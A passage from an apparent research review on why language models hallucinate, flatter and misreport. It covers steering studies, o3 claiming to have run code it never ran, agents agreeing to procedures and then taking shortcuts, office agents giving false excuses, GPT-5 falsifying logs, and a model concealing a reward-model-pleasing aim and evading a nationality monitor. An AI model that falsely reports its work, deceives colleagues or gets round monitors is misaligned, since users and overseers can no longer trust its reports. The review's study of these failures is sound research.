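Detectors also rarely worked outside the field they were trained on. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. In one model, a detector trained on finding security flaws in code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as more likely to be errors than wrong ones. However, some of these tasks have little to do with invention. Few people would call misjudging the mood of a financial news item a hallucination.

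In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested only factual questions, where detection held up much better. In Gemma-3-4B, a detector trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. But of the 22 neurons the method selected across three sets of questions, none was selected for all three. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty on non-zero weights favors dropping one of them, and the choice is close to arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the method hadn't selected.

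Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off. Accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons from the same layers. The drop is statistically significant but tiny, and a fix for hallucination should raise accuracy, not lower it. Some of the drop could come from the model refusing more often, because the scoring counted refusals as errors. They didn't check whether the intervention harmed the model's other abilities, which they call the most important gap.

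### Several directions for flattery

Other researchers start from the behaviours and compute a direction for each. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, extracts one direction for sycophancy and another for hallucination. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reuses the method. The researcher instructs a model first to show the trait and then just to be helpful, and subtracts the average activations for the second set of replies from the average for the first.

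Finding separate vectors for hallucination and flattery is weak evidence that they have separate causes, because two sets of instructions will yield two directions even if both traits share one cause. The hallucination direction also comes from a model instructed to make things up, which may differ from a model that mistakes a familiar name for a known fact. A more informative test is to measure how much steering along one direction changes the other behaviour.

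*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) made this measurement within flattery, separating sycophantic agreement (accepting a user's false claim), genuine agreement (accepting a true one) and praise for the user. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can call the user brilliant, agree that the answer is 5, or do both. The tests used arithmetic and simple facts that the models had demonstrably learned, so ignorance couldn't explain the errors.

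In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The model therefore seems to represent agreement first, and only later whether the claim is true. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both. The next table shows how much steering changed each target behaviour and whichever of the other two behaviours it affected most, averaged over layers.

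| Steering direction | Qwen3-30B, target | Qwen3-30B, other | Llama-3.1-8B, target | Llama-3.1-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 points | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

If a single wish to please caused both agreement and praise, the two should have changed together, and mostly they didn't. The evidence that praise is separate is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers wrote the praise and added it to the replies, so its direction may partly represent a kind of wording. Agreement was also separate on harder questions about common misconceptions, though less cleanly. On those questions, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours.

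Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" successfully without making these distinctions, and Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why that works. Suppose, to simplify, that agreement is the direction (1, 0) and praise is (0, 1). If the examples of sycophancy contain both, their average difference from non-sycophantic examples is something like (1, 1), and adding it increases both behaviours even though they are independent. Similarly, the few dozen H-neurons that affect four kinds of compliance may be several groups with different functions, which the regression happened to select together.

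Different kinds of flattery are more closely related in some models than in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion, when a user pushed back after the assistant had either corrected a false claim or declined to take sides. In Gemma-3-12B, the internal directions for the two behaviours nearly coincided (cosine 0.84), and steering along either one changed both behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were unrelated (cosine −0.11). The researchers could reduce Llama's agreement with opinions to 14% using one combined direction, and to 7% by adjusting two directions separately. So "it gives in to please" may describe one mechanism in Gemma and two in Llama.

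A small cosine alone is weak evidence of separate causes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers models with directions for characters, such as a sceptic. These directions reduce sycophancy about as well as a direction computed to reduce it, yet their cosine with that direction is below 0.17. Unrelated directions can evidently change the same behaviour, so the cross-effects in the table are better evidence than the cosines.

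Training could still link invention and flattery. The models trained to sound warm also made more mistakes on plain factual questions. But knowing that a model flatters its users isn't enough to predict that it also invents references, since the evidence from inside the models doesn't even support inferring one kind of flattery from another.

### The same equations for both faults

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue mathematically that sycophancy and hallucination have the same structure. They imagine a learner that wants approval and chooses between a flattering reply and an honest one. The true chances of approval are p_S for flattery and p_H for honesty. The learner, however, can't represent these as separate quantities. It assumes a single number θ, with

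P(approval of flattery) = θ and P(approval of honesty) = 1 − θ

so it takes every approval of flattery as a sign that honesty doesn't pay. If it has flattered in a share π of its replies, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

and it flatters whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering replies and 80% of honest ones. A learner that tracked both rates would be honest. If Xu and colleagues' learner starts by always flattering, it reaches θ = 0.6 and keeps flattering. If it starts out honest, it reaches θ = 0.2 and stays honest. Starting with flattery in more than 75% of replies leads to the first outcome, and starting with less leads to the second.

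Honesty is the only stable outcome when p_H, the rate at which honesty is rewarded, is above 0.5 and p_S, the rate for flattery, is below it. Rewarding honesty more often than flattery isn't enough, because if both rates are below 0.5, whichever behavior the learner has been using looks bad and it keeps switching between the two.

To model hallucination, Xu and colleagues replace the flattering reply with a fluent falsehood and the honest reply with a truthful one that may sound less assured. All the equations still apply because the researchers assumed that the learner confuses agreement with honesty in the first case and fluency with accuracy in the second. But the approval rates for the two faults can be entirely different. Suppose raters approve of 80% of honest corrections, 30% of flattery and 70% of confident falsehoods. The learner will then be honest with users who are wrong but may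 still invent facts. The shared equations therefore don't predict that the two errors occur together, or that one part of the model produces both.

The central assumption is also doubtful. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. This makes a learner that can't tell the two apart less plausible, but it doesn't refute the assumption, because a model could draw the distinction and still expect the same reward for both.

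Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each round, a model responded to a query containing a factual error and could see its ten most recent choices and their rewards. Over 50 rounds, the models settled on honesty where the theory predicted they would, often got stuck on one choice when both earned high rewards, and switched most when both earned low rewards. A much simpler rule of repeating a choice that was just rewarded and changing one that wasn't gives broadly the same pattern. The experiment also took place within prompts, so it doesn't show that training on human ratings works the same way.

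### Motives that belong to a character

Another view is that the model's wishes, whether one or several, belong to a character it plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model as a simulator with no goals of its own. When a prompt opens a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the model continues it as such an assistant would, and that character can appear to have beliefs and desires.

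The simulator doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the questions, and then names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not chosen an object at the start.

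Regenerating an answer also helps to distinguish outdated statements from invented ones. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup will say that France are the champions. This was true after the 2018 tournament, and the model should repeat it each time. Invented answers should vary, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. Attributing both errors to eagerness to please would not predict this difference.

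In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah extend the idea to finished assistants. They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of further training, they ask what sort of character would give the replies in the new data, and expect the model to become more like that character in general.

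The idea that a model imitates characters from its training text predicts some errors that no fixed motive would. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. That answer neither pleases the user nor hides ignorance, but it suits a character from the nineteenth century. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and would deliver the goods in person. Most characters in the training text are human, so an assistant modelled on them will sometimes describe itself as having a body.

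The account also predicts when training a model in one bad behavior will lead to others. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. Writing insecure code on request suggests someone following instructions, while writing it unasked suggests someone careless or malicious. An explanation based only on which outputs the training rewarded would have predicted the same result in both cases.

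On this view, invention and flattery should increase together in a model if the characters who do one in its training text usually do the other. That would fit the warm models, and it could explain why steering towards a sceptic reduces sycophancy. But characters, like motives, are easy to fit to an error after it happens, so the forecaster has to name the character beforehand, from the training data or the prompt. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. The account would not have helped predict that DeepSeek-V3 would miscount the Ds in its own name, because hardly any character in its training text would make that mistake.

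## False reports of work done and of reasoning followed

The assistant that told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer made a false statement about itself. People are quicker to call such a statement a lie than to call an invented reference one, because we expect speakers to know what they have just done. A person who misreports what they did a minute ago is usually hiding something, but we can infer the same of a model only if it has some record of what it did.

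### Two false accounts of a calculation

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When a user asked how it had got the answer, Haiku's reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers also traced how Haiku got 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths.

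Calling this concealment assumes that Haiku knows how it adds and hides it. The researchers found no sign of such knowledge, and they attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. Training adjusted the weights until the sums came out right, which produced the parallel paths. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. Imitation therefore predicts what the false report will say, not just that it will be false, which is all concealment predicts. A test could also distinguish the two explanations. If Haiku were hiding its method, it might be more forthcoming when the user said an odd method would be welcome, whereas an imitator would go on giving the schoolbook answer. However, the evidence is a single sum, and failing to find self-knowledge doesn't prove that there is none.

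In the second false account, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't work out that cosine, at least not directly. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand, and Haiku wrote out a calculation that reached the same answer by giving the cosine as 0.8. (If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) The tracing showed that Haiku had worked backwards, combining the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 to get 4/5. When the researchers suppressed the features for either number, or for dividing by 5, Haiku's value for the cosine moved away from 0.8.

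They also varied the number the user suggested, and Haiku's working consistently ended at the new number. On a problem Haiku could do, which needed the square root of 64, it got 8 every time, whatever the user suggested.

"It is trying to reach the user's number" is a goal-based description, and it is useful here because it predicts the false step in the middle as well as the final answer. If the user suggests a number h, Haiku should put the cosine at about h/5, so a suggestion of 3 should produce 0.6. Anyone can make that forecast without looking inside the model. The forecast applies only when Haiku can't do the calculation itself, because a general wish to agree with users would have distorted the square root as well.

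When Haiku fakes a calculation, its goal is just to arrive at the user's number. It has similar targets when it writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, it often activates features for a word that could end it, such as "rabbit", and then writes towards that word. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's short account of these findings, treats the faked calculation as a special case of this planning. That seems right to the extent that the target is a signal researchers can find and suppress in both cases. But it doesn't explain why Haiku aims at the user's number. Lindsey and colleagues suspect features for sycophancy or for using hints, but their method can't trace why attention heads attend where they do.

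When there was no hint, Haiku gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers saw no evidence of a real calculation, though their method may have missed one. The default "can't answer" signal, which makes Haiku decline questions about strangers, evidently didn't prevent the guess. Without a hint, Haiku had no number to aim for, so describing its goal gives little help in predicting which number it will write.

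### Code that never ran and images that weren't there

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, made claims like the one about the calculator often enough that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz titled a post about it *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, tested a version of o3 before its release and reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that it frequently claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When users pointed out mistakes, it often defended the claim or blamed a slip such as a copying error.

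The Transluce researchers suggested several causes. Some apply to any assistant: a tendency to make things up, agreement with a user who assumes that the model can run code, and ratings from people who can't check such claims. Others are specific to reasoning models. Developers reward these models for correct final answers, which doesn't train them to admit that they can't solve a problem. If a model had a code tool during much of its training, it may keep describing using the tool when it has none. The system also discards the model's written reasoning after each reply, so when a user asks how it reached an earlier answer, the model can't consult that reasoning and can only produce a plausible account.

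These causes lead to different predictions. If discarded reasoning is the cause, false accounts of earlier answers should become rarer when the reasoning stays available. If the missing tool is the cause, the model should claim to have used tools it had in training more often than other equipment. A wish to look competent predicts neither pattern. The causes are still hypotheses, which is how the Transluce researchers presented them.

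Halstead and Westover describe a related failure in o3-mini, a smaller model. They asked it for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written, which it could not do. They argue that with ordinary models it is hard to tell whether hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception caused a false claim of success, but that a reasoning model's written reasoning often reveals an intention to deceive. Such reasoning is better evidence for a motive than the false claim alone. They still list rival hypotheses and propose experiments to distinguish between them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it had taken, and the company said it had no satisfying explanation.

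A simpler test is to ask a model about something that isn't there. OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. According to the company, reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task, or to be overconfident, because this earns a high reward in training. The next table shows how often OpenAI classed a response as deceptive. It also includes results from the system cards, the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's models, including *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

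| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 87% | 9% | see below | see below |
| Image removed, strict output format | – | – | 34% | 89% |
| Image removed, lenient output format | – | – | 34% | 54% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Coding task obstructed or impossible | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

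OpenAI published the first two columns together and the last two together, so comparisons within each pair are safer than comparisons across them.

GPT-5's training offers a fairly simple explanation for its improvement. OpenAI had given the model tasks it couldn't complete, including questions with missing images and tasks with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting this. The rates fell furthest in those two situations. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions, GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. We might have expected a bigger gain there if the training had replaced a wish to look competent with a wish to be honest, so a habit learned from the training tasks fits the results better.

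GPT-5.2's failures with missing images are harder to explain by a general level of honesty, because its rate of deception in ordinary use fell at the same time. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict output requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer. Such a prompt leaves no room to mention that the image is missing, and the model followed the format instead. Strict formats seem to account for about 35 points of the 55-point rise in the failure rate since GPT-5.1. They don't explain the other 20 points, because the rate rose by that much even with lenient requirements.

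It is also doubtful that a model answering questions about a missing image has registered that the image is missing. *Mirage* reports that models score very well on image benchmarks without any images, and that one ranked first on a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. When the researchers explicitly told models to guess without the image, scores dropped markedly. If the models had been bluffing, they would already have known that the image was missing, and being told would have added nothing. The drop therefore suggests that they had been answering as though they had an image, although the instruction to guess may also have changed how they approached the questions. On this reading, the error is closer to a false belief than to a cover-up, and cues that usually accompany an image, such as a question about a chart, should predict it.

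### Promised procedures

A model can also misreport what it is about to do. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools. A typical instruction was to open each of 50 files individually, without scripts or helper agents. Shin compared what the models promised with the log of their actions:

compliance gap = (share of sessions in which the model agrees) − (share in which it complies)

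Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the instruction in all ten of its sessions and then took a shortcut each time, so its gap was 100 percentage points. None of the six models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instruction in any of the 60 sessions with default wording.

A forecaster would do better to look at the list of available tools than at the model's promise. Taking the delegation tool away raised compliance from 0% to 75%. Eagerness to please would predict that the models promise whatever the user asks, but not that they take the shortcut. Adding a wish to save effort would predict both, but we would then expect the models to weigh the effort saved against the quality of the result. Shin found that varying the tool's accuracy had no effect on how often they used it.

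Compliance also depended on the task. Models kept an audit trail as instructed 97% of the time but masked private data as instructed only 4% of the time. Shin's explanation is that raters who see only the text of a reply reward the model for agreeing, whether or not it does the work, and that models comply only where training has rewarded the procedure. Shin also offers a proof that such training inevitably produces a gap between agreeing and complying. The proof assumes that the reward never depends on what the model does, which is no longer true of every model, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 in coding environments with real obstacles. The tested models are also old by current standards.

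Nine people who read only the replies could not tell whether the model had done what it agreed to do. They identified none of 15 compliant sessions as compliant, and their agreement with one another was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model is not necessarily lying when it agrees. It writes "Yes, I will read each file individually" before it has called any tool, so the sentence may be a bad forecast of its own behaviour. A false claim afterwards to have read the files would be harder to excuse.

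### The dispute over "deception" and "scheming"

Researchers disagree about whether to describe agents as having motives at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It compares the research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

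The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, recorded and counted the signs of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that trainers were unknowingly prompting the right ones. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The more mundane hypothesis that Nim kept signing until the food arrived explains this better than grammar does. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of AI scheming seriously, but want research on it to state similarly mundane hypotheses, use control conditions, and avoid mentalistic words that the evidence doesn't support.

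One of their examples resembles the case of Haiku's cosine. When researchers slipped a hint into a question, models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases. After the addition example, we should be slower to interpret this omission as an attempt to deceive, as some people do, because a model may give a standard explanation without having access to how it actually reached its answer.

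The label "deceptive" can also be too broad to be useful for prediction. The behaviours that OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks as deceptive include asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. Knowing that a model often does one of these would help little in predicting whether it will falsely claim to have run code.

Smith and colleagues also point out that we can't call a statement a lie without knowing what the model believes, and that a prompt can change those beliefs. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new context may have changed its belief, in which case the statement is honest. They also describe a model trained to assess loan applications. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise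 disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. The reflex would do just as well in training, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the fact that the model got past the monitor.

### A reply from agents in an office

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend motive language as a forecasting tool. They argue that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than someone who doesn't. They make no claim about what the agent experiences.

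The experiment simulates an office in which agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Alice and Carol must take one job each, and one of the jobs means working with Bob. Private messages reveal that both women avoid Bob because of past harassment. The agents' instructions forbid revealing private matters, but the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. Alice's agent, which has no instruction to deceive anyone, can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or accept the job with Bob.

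Of 140 agents running on open models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 41 made false claims, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for the other job. Another 66 misled their colleagues with true statements, and the remaining 28 did neither.

The best evidence for a motive comes from a variant with a control. Bob was only free for a first meeting at 4 p.m., and another colleague had asked Alice for help at the same time. In eight of ten runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's agent presented the appointment with the colleague as fixed and as a reason to avoid Bob's job. When the researchers removed the preference to avoid Bob, agents usually asked the colleague to move the appointment. The scheduling conflict was the same in both versions, so the preference explains why the agent called the appointment fixed.

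Taraz and colleagues have not measured how well their claim about the second half of a run holds, however. They cite Dennett and remark that it usually held in their experiments, but they did not score any forecasts. To test it, one could stop each run halfway and ask two forecasters to predict the rest, one using an inferred goal and the other using only how often agents in earlier runs took each action. The comparison would need some runs without the preference, or with a different one, because when 135 of 140 agents pursue the same goal, the base rate already captures most of what one could predict from the goal.

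The published counts give a rough idea of what such a test might find. In 65 runs, both agents wanted to avoid Bob, and in 54 of these (83%) neither gave way. A forecaster who expected each agent to keep its goal would usually have been right about the outcome. But the goal doesn't determine the method. A forecaster who knew only that an agent wanted to avoid Bob would do best to guess that it would mislead without stating a falsehood, and would be right for 49% of agents.

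The confidentiality instruction and the model predict the method better. The share of agents that revealed the preference fell from 71% with no confidentiality instruction to 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one. The model's effect varied between the main experiment and the excuse runs. Every agent running on Kimi K3 made false or misleading claims in the main experiment, but Kimi K3 used the 4 p.m. excuse in at most two of ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in eight, yet 11 of its 20 agents in the main experiment made no deceptive statement. Some of the variation between experiments may come from the stricter confidentiality instruction in the excuse runs.

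The agents' written reasoning also supports the worry about shifting beliefs. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had first acknowledged that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. One agent noted that calling Carol "strong for T2", the job without Bob, would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that this was "not a lie". Whether that agent lied depends on which line of its reasoning we take as its belief. The goal of keeping Carol away from Bob stayed the same throughout, so it was a better basis for prediction than the belief.

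### Longer tasks and single answers

One reason to expect motives to predict better over a long task than in a single answer is that evidence accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that each observed step has a probability of 0.6 if the model has a particular goal and 0.5 under a rival explanation. One step favours the goal by only 1.2 to 1, but 20 steps favour it by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. We can hardly tell what goal a model had from a single invented reference, but by the middle of a long run we may know.

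Long tasks also contain obstacles, which help distinguish a goal from a habit. When their colleagues pressed them, the office agents kept the same goal but changed tactics, switching reasons, refusing to explain or asking for more time. A single factual question rarely lets a model show such persistence.

An agent's explicit goal can also help predict when it will falsify a record. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of runs when its goal was weakly worded, and substantially more often when it was told that nothing else mattered. Summerfield and colleagues would object that the stronger prompt practically orders the model to put the goal first, so the result is poor evidence of what the model would do unprompted. That is a fair objection to calling the behavior scheming, but a forecaster who can read the prompt can still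 use the goal it supplies to predict the behavior.

A goal can also come from training. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The model had read fictional reports of these biases, including a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Nobody trained it to write such verses, but it wrote them more and more often as the researchers trained it to exploit other biases on the list. We would have predicted this if we had assumed that the model wanted to satisfy the reward model, but not from a list of the behaviours that training had rewarded.

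A feature for these biases was active inside that model in all 100 test conversations. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. The researchers had also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it kept its aim secret when asked. "Concealment" is a reasonable word here because the model represents the aim, acts on it and has learned to deny it. Lindsey and colleagues showed none of this for the model's claim that it carried the 1.

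Some of this model's behaviour also had a second cause. Training had directly rewarded it for adding chocolate to recipes, and when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Ordinary cooking features contributed most to that answer, and the features for the biases contributed only weakly. But the answer changed to "vegetables" when the researchers steered against the bias features, so the weak contribution still mattered. A forecaster relying on the goal would have predicted both answers correctly but missed the habit that contributed most to "Chocolate".

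Attributing motives doesn't always improve prediction on long tasks. The agents in Shin's study worked through many files, and the tools available to them still predicted their shortcuts better than any wish did. The benefit seems to depend on whether something keeps the goal stable, such as an instruction, a user's known preference or deliberate training, and on whether we want to predict the direction of the work or the particular false sentence. Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of motive-based forecasts for long runs and single answers, so an advantage on long runs is still only a reasonable expectation.

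## How well people predict where models will fail

The comparisons so far are based on an ideal forecaster, who works out what a motive or training history implies and sticks to it. Researchers have found that ordinary people's forecasts about models are often poor.

People may mispredict where a model will fail because they attribute a motive to it, such as a wish to please, or because they assume it has a human profile of abilities. In a human profile, the questions people find easy are easy for the model too, and skill in one subject goes with skill in related ones. A person can make either mistake without the other. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot has no wishes may still expect it to count the keys in a photograph correctly because it can do calculus.

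| Question | Forecast from a human profile of abilities | Forecast from a wish to please |
|---|---|---|
| Count overlapping keys in a photograph | Rarely wrong | None |
| Hard calculation | Often wrong | None |
| The same calculation, after the user suggests a wrong answer | Often wrong | Wrong more often than without the suggestion |

Most experiments on people's forecasts use questions like the first two, so they mainly test the assumption about abilities.

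### Generalising from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the human generalisation function, their term for what people infer about a model from a single answer. Participants estimated the probability that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

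People did not change their minds after seeing most randomly chosen pairs of questions. When they did, they changed them in consistent ways. A small language model trained on the judgements predicted which pairs would change people's minds with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right.

People's inferences were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2-70B correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps, and this made people more confident that it would answer a similar question correctly. It got that question wrong, although the wording was almost identical.

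Vafa and colleagues then compared people's beliefs, as the small model predicted them, with the performance of eight language models. If b is the belief that a model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for a question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where α sets how much a wrong answer matters. They divided the average score by its highest possible value. Somebody who weighs errors this way should rely on the model only when b is above α/(1 + α), the same arithmetic that tells an exam candidate when to guess.

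GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, with α at 1 and the worst, 0.379, with α at 99. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse under human direction when mistakes matter a lot, but the scores with α at 99 differ very little, and the best, for the much weaker Alpaca, was 0.392. When α is that high, the score is close to the average chance people gave a model of being wrong on the questions it did get wrong. People would therefore have given both models' wrong answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. The main problem was that people couldn't foresee either model's errors.

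One likely reason is that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence otherwise (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Dreyfuss and Raux formalize this idea in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). They assume that people judge an AI as they would a student, assigning it a single level of ability and rating tasks by how hard humans find them.

Suppose strong students fail 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, while weak students fail 20% and 80%. Failing an easy question then multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 10, while failing a hard one multiplies them by only about 2.7. It therefore makes sense to infer more from a student's failure on an easy question. But if a model's failures don't follow what people find difficult, its failure on an easy question is no more informative than its failure on a hard one.

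Dreyfuss and Raux tested the account on 414 school mathematics questions. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% right and people got 67%. ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how many people had missed a question, yet the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on questions that people find hard. As questions got harder for people, their estimates fell about half as steeply as those of 222 others who predicted a person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a question people find easy than when it failed a hard one.

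Parents reacted in a similar way to Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 of them useless answers in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some were mistakes a person might make, like explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, like recommending baby food in response to the same question. Parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless, but the strange ones reduced trust more. Of the parents who saw them, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents gave too much weight to how odd its failures looked.

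### How far human difficulty is a guide

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. In nearly every case, questions that people expected to be harder were also harder for the models. People's expectations of difficulty therefore helped predict errors, but there was almost no difficulty level at which a user could safely stop checking the models' answers. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level.

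Later training had also replaced many of the models' non-answers with plausible wrong answers, and people checking the output often accepted them as correct. Checking worked well only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are quick to verify.

Human judgement is still useful for some newer models. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of scientific experiments, experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

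Among easy questions, human difficulty is a much worse guide to where models will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had solved the first question in each group, usually in about a minute. At least one of a panel of recent models had also failed each of the 544 questions at least once.

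Kelly and colleagues then asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, the probability of getting all four questions in a group right four times each.

| Model | One try | One question, four tries, all right | Four questions, four tries each, all right | Last measure if failures on the four questions were unrelated |
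|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% |

The last column is the second percentage raised to the fourth power. It is only slightly lower than the actual result, so a model's failure on one question is weak evidence that it will fail the other three. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first two percentages are almost equal, so it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Someone who has seen it miscount the mugs in one picture should expect it to miscount them again, but not to have much trouble with a similar picture.

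A better clue is whether other models failed the same question. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and the other three caused few errors. But Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that models fail, which may have made the failures overlap more. In *HumanVQA* (2026), at least 85% of participants correctly answered 518 of the questions about images. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of these correctly. Each of the other 257 was missed by at least one model, but only two were missed by nine or more, so a user can't apply one list of difficult images to every model.

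People and models also tended to do badly on different kinds of question. Across the 19 kinds in Kelly and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. In the final set, the models were slightly less accurate on questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%).

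This is compatible with the earlier finding that a question's difficulty for humans predicts model errors. Kelly and colleagues wrote all their questions to make models fail, and the questions cover a narrow range of difficulty, which weakens any correlation. Human difficulty may help predict errors when comparing a school exercise with a research problem, but be useless when comparing two questions that each take a minute.

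The benchmark doesn't establish that people are more reliable than models. People who tried the first question in each group got 90.8% right, which is below the leading models' accuracy, and nobody tested whether a person could answer sixteen questions in a row correctly.

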